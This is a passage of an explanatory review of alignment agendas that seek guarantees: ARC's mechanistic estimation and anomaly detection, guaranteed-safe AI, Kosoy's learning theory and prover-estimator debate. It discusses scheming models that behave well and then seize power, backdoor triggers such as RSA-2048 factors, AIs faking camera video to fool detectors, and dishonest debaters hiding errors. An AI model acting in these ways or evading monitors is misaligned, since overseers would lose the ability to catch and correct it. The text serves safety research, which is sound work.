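Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could decide what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards good explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model involved in deception. ARC's plan in 2025 was to score explanations by the importance of their subject, but Matolcsi saw no way to do this.

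Christiano replied that ARC no longer needs one. It is now looking for a single explanation of the whole network, about as long as the network itself, and leaves unimportant details for the estimator to work out when it has more time. This removes the problem of choosing between topics if an explanation of that length can hold all of the network's structure and the search can find it with about as much compute as training. Those are ARC's two assumptions, so the objection now depends on whether they hold. Christiano also says that ARC must still choose which facts to learn from the data. He would learn whatever is needed to predict the model's performance, on the theory that this includes everything the model could have learned.

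ARC has a less developed answer for behaviour that depends on outside tools. If a model runs code or searches the web, its success depends partly on the code interpreter and on what other people have written. Matolcsi could not see how ARC could explain the model's real behaviour using only what the model knows. Christiano would include facts about the tools, such as that a calculator gives correct results, and learn those facts by prediction, as a model does. He admits that ARC has given this less attention. The plan is reasonable, but no evidence yet shows that it works.

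Matolcsi's remaining objection was about explanations that appeal to goals. People explain why a shop has food by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock the shelves. An explanation of an AI's behaviour may need similar steps, since the AI deals with people and perhaps with other AIs. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond in the vault" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the video. Christiano agreed about one case, in which an AI builds another AI to do the job. He said that ARC's plan can't guarantee that the second AI is aligned, and that the first would have to solve that problem with whatever methods researchers had given it. His answer gives up a guarantee that some readers might have expected from a worst-case agenda, and it leaves open how far an explanation may rely on the goals of the people and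 AIs that a model deals with.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail, so the exchange ended there.

He also objects that a model could have a trigger that nobody can produce in advance. For example, it might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A randomly chosen number of the right length has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of those factors, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be far too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem and says that D would have to include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing this.

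### What remains undefined

All of this concerns estimating how often the catastrophe detector would return 1, but a sufficiently capable model might also fool the detector. ARC intends to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, a way of noticing when a good result has come about for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an AI system that predicts what the cameras around a diamond will show. The aim is to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which somebody tampers with the cameras.

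Neyman sketches how this would fit into training. Developers would make the detector C robust enough that the model could fool it only on purpose. They would then explain why C normally returns 0 on the training data, and build an anomaly detector A that returns 1 whenever C returns 0 for some other reason. The model would train to minimise

𝔼[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

so it would be penalised for a catastrophe and also for an unusual absence of one.

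It is hard to define what makes a reason unusual. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with tiny robots, and an AI that defeats them with its own tiny robots. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in training, so the anomaly detector might raise a false alarm. A looser standard could miss a real betrayal, because a schemer could behave well at first and later attack for the same reason, to gain power.

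ARC has considered detecting tampering by removing some of an AI's actions, since incomplete tampering tends to fail visibly. If half of the actions were removed and one camera then showed the diamond while another showed an empty vault, the AI was probably faking the video. But an honest AI that was defending the cameras from a robber would look guilty too, because removing half of its actions would let the robber tamper with some of the cameras.

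Even a clear definition might not lead to a practical method. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC considers whether two quite different mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time. It finds some theoretical reason to think they could, and suggests four ways developers might still deal with tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler anomaly detectors and found that some worked well on particular tasks but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

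Winer says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explanations, and Winer's overview lists it as optional. But it seems necessary in Neyman's version of the plan. Without it, developers would need a detector that a more capable model couldn't fool, and the difficulty of building one is a large part of why they might need ARC's methods.

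The plan's final step also requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs and so defines what the model is aligned to, even if the function is far too slow to use directly. ARC mentions two possibilities: deferring to people's later decisions, or having the model estimate what an idealised future version of its user would want. Winer favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The score must not reward the AI for changing the user's mind, so developers would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

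Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects ARC won't be able to test any solution for years. He hopes to work on it himself, but says few people understand both ARC's methods and the rest of alignment well enough to make progress. A partial answer may be enough at first, because Christiano mainly wants to rule out egregious misalignment. A score that reliably detected attempts to seize power or sabotage the training of later models would help greatly with that.

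## What the Center's methods can do so far

ARC's methods can beat sampling on some networks with random weights, and can match or beat it on trained networks with up to 32 weights. Its researchers began with random networks because these have no structure from training, so the estimator can work without an explanation. Trained networks are harder, but they are the ones that matter for safety.

### Random half-spaces

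The first test case was geometric. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space splits the space into a positive half and a negative half. The task is to estimate what share of points lie in the positive half for every direction. Sampling does this by picking random points and counting how many qualify.

ARC's algorithm adds the directions one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that is roughly 1 on the region not yet excluded and 0 elsewhere. For each new direction, it sets the polynomial to 0 on the negative side, then replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. After the last direction, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

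A polynomial of degree 0 is a number. Each direction halves it, so the estimate after k directions is 1/2ᵏ. A polynomial of degree 1 also records which way the surviving region leans. If a new direction points much the same way as an earlier one, more than half of the region survives, and the estimate accounts for this. To compete with 1/ε² samples, the algorithm uses the largest degree d for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, with time for 10,000 samples, d is 2.

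The same approach works for some other random problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible inputs satisfy a random logical formula. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these problems has learned parameters. In late 2025, ARC had no general solution for directions chosen by a learning algorithm, or even for random directions that favour some parts of the space over others.

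ARC also hoped to show that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error from N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an estimator whose squared errors add up to a finite total must improve slightly faster than sampling. If some mechanistic estimator always had a finite total, ARC could have used that property as a formal substitute for the undefined word "mechanistic", and AI systems could have searched for estimators that had it.

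*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports estimators with this property for random logical formulas and a few other problems. It also presents a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample a small piece of bad news for the agenda as a whole, but it leaves ARC's main conjecture without a simple formal substitute.

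### Random neural networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) moved on to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of an MLP takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed non-linear function to them, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They gave each network random weights and set out to estimate its average output when the inputs follow a bell curve. The estimate has to be right for that particular network, so a general formula for random networks isn't enough.

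Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network. It describes the values in each layer with summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the values depart from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The algorithm works forward through the network:

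1. It starts from the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of one another.
2. At each weight matrix W, it updates the cumulants with a simple rule. The means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ.
3. At each ReLU, it approximates the new cumulants from the old ones, using a truncated series.
4. At the output, it returns the mean.

In a network of width 256, a neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of 256 inputs, where the weights have a variance of 2/256. The sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. After ReLU, the output has a mean of 1/√π, or about 0.56, and a variance of about 0.68. The mean of a neuron in the second layer is about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights, so the algorithm can calculate it directly.

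The errors come from the ReLU steps. Values that have passed through a ReLU no longer follow a bell curve, so an exact description would need cumulants of every order. The algorithm tracks them only up to some order K. A higher K is more accurate for wide networks but requires tracking many more cumulants. A layer of width 256 has about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. For K of 3 or more, Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order cumulants, which saves a factor of about the width.

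They also had to treat each neuron's relation to itself separately. Two different neurons are only weakly correlated in a wide network, so the errors from cutting the series short shrink as the width grows. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so the errors from these terms don't shrink. When these terms weren't treated separately, the method's error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer match sampling.

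Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm and sampling both need time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε² in a network of width n. The compressed version needs time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial non-linear functions, though the researchers expect it to extend to others such as ReLU. The result holds on average over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for weights that somebody chose to cause trouble.

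The experiments compared the algorithm's estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by about 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Wu and colleagues' conjecture about the error explains the decline. They think the squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would raise that limit by a factor of 8³ = 512. Sampling's error, measured the same way, does not depend on depth.

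The method does especially well on rare events, where ARC most needs it to. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the final ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so the average output was a small probability. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for events as rare as 1 in 570,000. It beat the alternatives, including guessing zero, until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. Sampling with the same compute is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700.

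They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees stop applying once a network is partly trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the inductive step would be to follow it through training, which he expects to be much harder.

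### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026 ARC invited the public to do better on the same problem, starting with networks of eight hidden layers of width 256 (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which ran the contest, scored each entry by multiplying its squared error by the fraction of the compute budget it used, counting any fraction below a half as a half. Lower scores were better, and contestants could use any method, including sampling.

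AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a much harder target, with 32 layers and a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. When the phase closed in August, a contestant, jamesrahenry, used a language model to help survey the published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). The survey is unofficial but detailed, and it mostly reports the contestants' own measurements.

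Most of the strong entries improved on sampling by choosing the inputs carefully. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran each network on a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly over all directions and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Several other contestants independently built almost the same set. One of them proved that, in an idealised model of very wide networks, no fixed set of the same size with positive weights could do more than about 0.02% better.

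*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries, one for each approach. The higher-scoring entry combined the even set of inputs with a correction calculated from the weights. The mechanistic entry kept the cumulant method but regenerated the fourth-order cumulants from a few numbers instead of storing them all. In the team's tests on 32-layer networks, it had 48% less error than ordinary fourth-order propagation and used about a two-hundredth of the computation. It still scored about two and a half times worse than plain sampling.

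| Phase 1 entry | Approach | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Leader in August | Unpublished at the time | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi, best score | Chosen inputs with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skye_nygaard | Chosen inputs | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | Random inputs | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | Modified cumulant propagation | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |

The best published entries were therefore better forms of sampling. Once an evenly spread set of inputs is fixed, testing it involves no randomness, but ARC doesn't count this as mechanistic because it still generalises from the inputs tried. ARC offered separate prizes for ideas, and told contestants in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that the judges were most interested in mechanistic methods.

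The contest also supplied independent evidence about depth. Team Puffi found that error grew roughly as the depth to the power 2.7 for third-order propagation and 4.1 for fourth-order propagation, close to the powers of 3 and 4 that Wu and colleagues conjectured. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with sampling at a range of widths and depths, giving sampling twice as many runs as the network's width. The analytic method stayed ahead to a greater depth in wider networks. At width 64 it fell behind before 24 layers, while at width 1,024 it stayed ahead to about 48 layers or more. At the contest's width and depth, the two were about level when sampling had 512 runs. But the contest allowed about 65,000 runs, and extra runs improve sampling but not a fixed analytic approximation.

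Another contestant measured how much better methods based on cumulants could get. Given the exact means and covariances at every layer, such a method would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, well ahead of Team Puffi. Given each neuron's exact third- and fourth-order cumulants as well, it would have scored 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, better than the leader in the table. Nobody can get those exact values without first solving most of the problem. But the result suggests that cumulants hold enough information, and that the difficulty is stopping errors from building up over 32 layers.

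These rankings are provisional. AIcrowd removed two entries with far better scores, and by 18 August it had not announced results on the held-out networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out that one entry used varying amounts of compute on the 50 public networks but exactly the same amount on all 50 private ones, which suggests it may have recognised the public ones. AIcrowd planned to use new networks to decide the final prizes, which it would announce on 1 October.

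The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of width 1,024. The ratio of depth to width (L/n) was 1/64, the same as in a four-layer network of width 256, so cumulant methods should have done better. In late August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) described an entry that took 75% of its estimate from covariance propagation and 25% from sampling. The entry used about 9% of the budget and reduced the error by about 25% from its baseline. Such blends are useful engineering, but a purely mechanistic estimate could not use sampling.

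### Trained networks

The estimator has needed no explanation in any of the problems so far. ARC first seriously attempted a case that needs one with a two-layer MLP that had a very wide hidden layer, random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. Cumulant propagation could fail on this network. It discards high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training may have made them large.

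ARC instead treats the output before its final non-linear step as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients determine all the cumulants. For example, if x follows a standard bell curve and the output is ax + b(x² − 1), the mean is 0, the variance is a² + 2b², and the third cumulant is 6a²b + 8b³. With many inputs, the coefficients form large tables, and each cumulant is an infinite sum over ways of combining the tables.

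The explanation would supply the tables. They fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is compared against, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them while the second layer trains. The remaining problem was the infinite sum, which in November 2025 ARC could approximate by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It was still looking for a faster method for hidden layers that were large but not enormous. A complete solution would cover only networks with one trained layer on top of a random one.

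ARC has also tried to explain fully trained networks by hand, using the tiny models in AlgZoo. AlgZoo's main examples read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and handles lists of two, so it only has to find the smaller number. Because the model uses ReLU, its decision depends on which of a few wedges of the plane the two numbers fall in. ARC checked each wedge and found that the model errs only in a thin sliver along the line where the numbers are equal. From the width of the sliver, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

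The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. The next model has 32 weights, handles lists of length three and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the checking, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. This model is the largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands.

ARC put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but only partly succeeded. It worked out what 5 of the model's 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, for example, and others track the largest number with one entry left out. ARC understood this idea well enough to build a better model by hand, with 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and small errors in the analysis added up. ARC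 could not use its partial understanding to estimate the model's accuracy well, and has offered the problem as a public challenge. It would consider matching sampling on most of the larger models in AlgZoo "a major research breakthrough".

The 432-weight model is a reason for caution about interpretability as well as about ARC's methods. Researchers could identify meaningful parts of the model and even reuse its design, but they still couldn't predict how often it would be wrong. An explanation that covers only those parts may not account for the model's errors.

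ARC's only comparison on language models was also discouraging. In earlier work on low-probability estimation, Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular rare output. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to cases too rare to observe. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. Matolcsi cites the experiments as a case in which the method inspired by ARC's agenda did worse than the baseline. They test that agenda imperfectly, because activation extrapolation starts from sampled values and uses no explanation of the network. But they are the closest ARC has come to the agenda's intended use, and importance sampling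 depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output, which ARC hopes to avoid.

### The distance to a frontier model

| | Furthest result | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size, random weights | Beats sampling by 10–100 times with about 330,000 weights | Perhaps a trillion weights |
| Size, trained weights | Roughly matches sampling with 32 weights | Perhaps a trillion weights |
| Training | Partial method for one trained layer above a random one | Every layer trained |
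| Architecture | Random MLPs and tiny recurrent networks | Transformers that reread their own output |
| Data | Inputs drawn from a known formula | Text, code and images |

There is a known way to extend the methods to very large networks if the weights are random. Accuracy depends on the ratio of depth to width, and very large networks can be wide enough to keep that ratio low. A random MLP with 100 layers of width 10,000 would have a ratio of 1/100, which is lower than in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat sampling. They don't know whether mechanistic methods can match sampling when the depth grows without limit or the width stays fixed.

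Training is the largest gap, and nobody has shown how to close it. ARC wants to record structure as training adds it to the network. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part, which cumulant propagation could handle, but they leave the details to future work. The division would have to be very accurate, judging by how much trouble the dense connections caused in a 432-weight model.

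ARC thinks that adapting its MLP method to random transformers might be a fairly short project. It expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they apply the same weights repeatedly, which can create complicated structure even without training. This matters for language models, which also reuse their weights for every word they write and feed each word back in. ARC thinks solving random recurrent networks could be major progress towards the whole matching sampling principle.

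One partial way to handle real data is to replace it with summary statistics. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research that trained small models using the means and covariances of images of handwritten digits instead of the images themselves. That may be enough for digits, which all have roughly the same layout, but means and covariances would lose most of what matters in a paragraph of text. ARC has its own plan, which is to learn the simplest facts that fit the data, but it hasn't yet tested it.

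## Other agendas that seek guarantees

Three other programmes seek guarantees but, unlike ARC's, don't need to explain a trained network. Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI want a proof about the network's behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy is working on a theory of agents that could be used to derive a safe design. Geoffrey Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and their colleagues want to train AIs by having them argue before a human judge, under rules that reward honesty.

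### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous systems be required to give a quantitative safety guarantee, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants are. A regulator might limit the yearly rate of accidents of a given size, and the developer would have to show that the system stays below that limit.

The guarantee needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, and produces a certificate that others can audit. At best, the certificate is a formal proof that covers all inputs. It could also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier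 gets more computing time.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such guarantees. They note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, and the comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a bridge, may behave differently when it is being tested.

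A safety proof depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, and in the model its brakes can slow it by 5 to 8 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so it lies between 6.25 and 10 metres. If the vehicle always keeps 10 metres clear ahead, a verifier can prove that it will never hit a stationary obstacle. But on ice the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. The vehicle would then need 25 metres to stop, and the proof would no longer apply.

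The obvious objection is that nobody can write an accurate model of everything a powerful AI might affect, especially of how people will react to it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the model cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, overestimate them. They also allow several models at once, or a probability distribution over models. In the example, engineers could widen the range of braking to between 2 and 8. The guarantee would then also hold on ice, but the vehicle would have to keep 25 metres clear or slow down to about 6.3 metres per second.

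Another safeguard is to check the model while the system runs. Nora Ammann, who directs the British government's programme on this subject, wants software that compares incoming observations with the model and raises an alarm when they don't match (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). For example, a vehicle that slowed less than the model predicted at one junction could drive more cautiously to the next.

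These replies are convincing for brakes, because engineers know which quantities matter and can put limits on them, but much less so for an AI that designs drugs or advises a government. Its developers may not know what they have left out of the model, and a model that allowed for anything people might do would rule out most useful actions. An AI that wanted to cause harm could also search for a plan whose harm the model leaves out, just as the AI in Shlegeris's example searches for an action that all ten checkers miss. A run-time alarm helps only if the discrepancy appears before the harm is done.

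Writing the specification is also difficult. To forbid an AI from harming people, someone has to define harm and causation formally. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions, and Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This limit works for an outcome like a blackout but is harder to apply to a persuasive argument.

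The best evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its researchers put formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), into real machines such as a manned helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attempts to break in. The world model in this work is mostly a description of a computer, which people designed and understand. The main limitation was labour, because proofs became much harder to write as programs grew. AI could remove that limitation by writing the proofs, and nobody would have to trust the AI, since a small, well-tested program can check each proof. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want.

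Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a much bolder aim: to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified gatekeeper, which would block any action it couldn't show to be safe. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why it later cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid for specialised machine learning. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, thought it more likely than not that no applicant would deserve the money, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the required abilities. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification instead.

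Ammann took over the programme from Dalrymple in spring 2026, after he had run it for almost three years (ARIA, 2026). In her May 2026 plan, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend.

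Such a firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't align any model. Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because how much AI can help her programme depends on how reliable it is. A misaligned model couldn't get a false proof past the checker, but it could still refuse to find valid ones or mislead people about what a specification meant.

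### The learning-theoretic agenda

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that can represent uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Kosoy has been working out how an agent could learn under that sort of uncertainty, partly with funding from ARIA. She eventually aims to prove that a particular AI design pursues its user's goals, given clearly stated assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her fullest account of the programme, compares such a proof to one in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but people can learn from it which assumptions they have to check.

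Most theories of learning assume the truth is somewhere among the learner's hypotheses. This fails when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting each hypothesis describe only part of the world. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent assumes an adversary will choose from the set, and looks for the action with the best worst case.

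Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and each win is worth one point. It has two hypotheses about how often the machines pay out:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40–90% | 50–60% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 70–80% | 20–30% |

If hypothesis 1 is true, machine A is worth at least 0.4 points per round and machine B at least 0.5, so the cautious choice is B. (Someone who replaced each range with its midpoint would choose A, at 0.65 against 0.55.) If hypothesis 2 is true, the cautious choice is A, with a worst case of 0.7. In general, the value of hypothesis h is

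V_h = max over actions a of [ min over distributions P in h(a) of 𝔼_P[reward] ]

and the learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T · V_h* − 𝔼[total reward]

where h* is the true hypothesis. The learner knows the table but not which row is true, and it has to keep its regret low in either case.

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and there are 10,000 rounds, so the benchmark is 5,000 points. The learner starts with machine A, which would be the better choice under hypothesis 2. If the adversary makes A pay out 40% of the time, the learner will have won about 40 times after 100 rounds, when hypothesis 2 predicts at least 70. It rules out hypothesis 2 and switches to B, having fallen about 10 points behind the benchmark. The adversary could instead make A pay out 75% of the time. The learner would then never discover its mistake, but it would have no regret, because it would earn about 7,500 points,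 which is more than the benchmark.

However, the benchmark sets only a minimum. If A would really have given a reward 90% of the time, a learner that settled on B has no regret by this measure, even though it missed out on more than 3,000 points.

With many similar hypotheses, the learner needs longer to tell them apart. Kosoy showed that in a broad class of such problems, regret over T rounds need only grow in proportion to √T. If the constant were 1, regret would be 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points over a million, so the average loss per round would fall from 0.01 points to 0.001. Alex Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a wider range of decisions in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

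Those results left open whether a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one special case. In that case, the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, rewards are a linear function of both, and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome through linear equations. A simple version of the algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that there is reason to think possible, chooses the action with the best worst case inside that region, and repeats that action many times. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the algorithm expands the region to include it.

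Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every instance unless P = NP. They call their result a small step towards alignment, which seems right. An algorithm could still work on the instances that matter in practice, but Kosoy's programme is meant to guarantee that it will, and the real world is much more complex than a ball with linear rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, though on the measure that infra-Bayesian agents are designed to optimise.

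The slot machines also leave out irreversible harm, which is what makes misaligned AI frightening, because a bad choice affects only one round. Suppose instead that the learner must choose between two doors, one leading to a point every round for ever and the other to nothing for ever. It doesn't know which is which, and it can't come back. Even if it tosses a coin, it loses T/2 points on average over T rounds, so no learning algorithm can keep its regret low. Kosoy calls such irreversible choices traps. One of her ideas is to start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover others, but she admits that in a rich enough world an agent could only do this approximately.

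She also has a provisional alignment method, which she calls physicalist superimitation. The AI would treat itself as one part of the universe, work out which other parts are agents, and identify its user by the unusually close causal loop between the two. It would then infer the user's goals and pursue them more effectively than the user could. Because it would consult only the user's past, it would have no incentive to change the user's mind. ARC has yet to rule out that incentive for its own scoring function.

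Almost all of this is informal. It depends on a conjecture that two agents of the right type will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. It also requires that an agent's behaviour determ、ine its goals closely enough, and Kosoy has acknowledged that her original statement of one conjecture about this was false. Some critics object that people don't have consistent goals to infer. She answers that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a theory, but a proof that relies on it won't protect people if their values turn out to be inconsistent.

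In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so in time. Her plan starts with foundations, then moves to toy models, and then to a model realistic enough to build under ideal conditions, for example if all work on AI capabilities stopped and developers had 100 years. Researchers would then improve on that model before anyone built the real system.

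The group is tiny. According to an undated funding appeal, it had two researchers, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, and wanted to hire a third researcher (Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*). The appeal raised nothing, but Vinayak Pathak, co-author of the October paper, now works there too. Kosoy says she has more problems ready to work on than competent people to work on them.

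### Debate with guarantees

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. The researchers want a guarantee that training the AIs to win the judge's verdict will also train them to give correct answers.

A judge can settle a dispute about a very long argument without reading all of it. Suppose one AI claims to have done a calculation with about a million steps, and another says the result is wrong. The second AI picks the half it thinks contains the mistake, then half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one step, which the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value, then that the fault lies in a call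 to a library, then that the documentation describes a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

This works if the honest debater can find the mistake. In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into claims so hard to check that nobody can find the false one. For example, a quick test can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. If the honest debater has to pick one to challenge, it will usually pick a true claim and lose. People ran into this problem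 by accident in earlier debate experiments.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but then debate loses much of its advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the roles instead. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it scores only if it is right.

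In the prime-number example, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover's whole argument therefore fails. To win its points back, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If it says that some estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the subclaim is false. Its expected gain is

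0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The honest player now only has to know at least as much as its opponent about where the mistake is, instead of having to find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in these debates can secure a minimum score against any estimator, provided that it knows the answer to every subclaim and that its argument is stable. They also prove that a prover can do well only by answering correctly. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator with only somewhat more computing power that holds the prover's average score close to the honest prover's minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly.

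Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so the chance that the conclusion changes is at most four times the chance that any one study is wrong. If each study has a 2% chance of being badly flawed, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of changing. But an argument that needs all of its 50 steps to be correct, each with a 2% chance of error, could be wrong every time. An honest prover may lose if all its arguments are unstable. This makes debate less useful but not less safe, because the estimator can still beat false arguments, whether or not they are stable.

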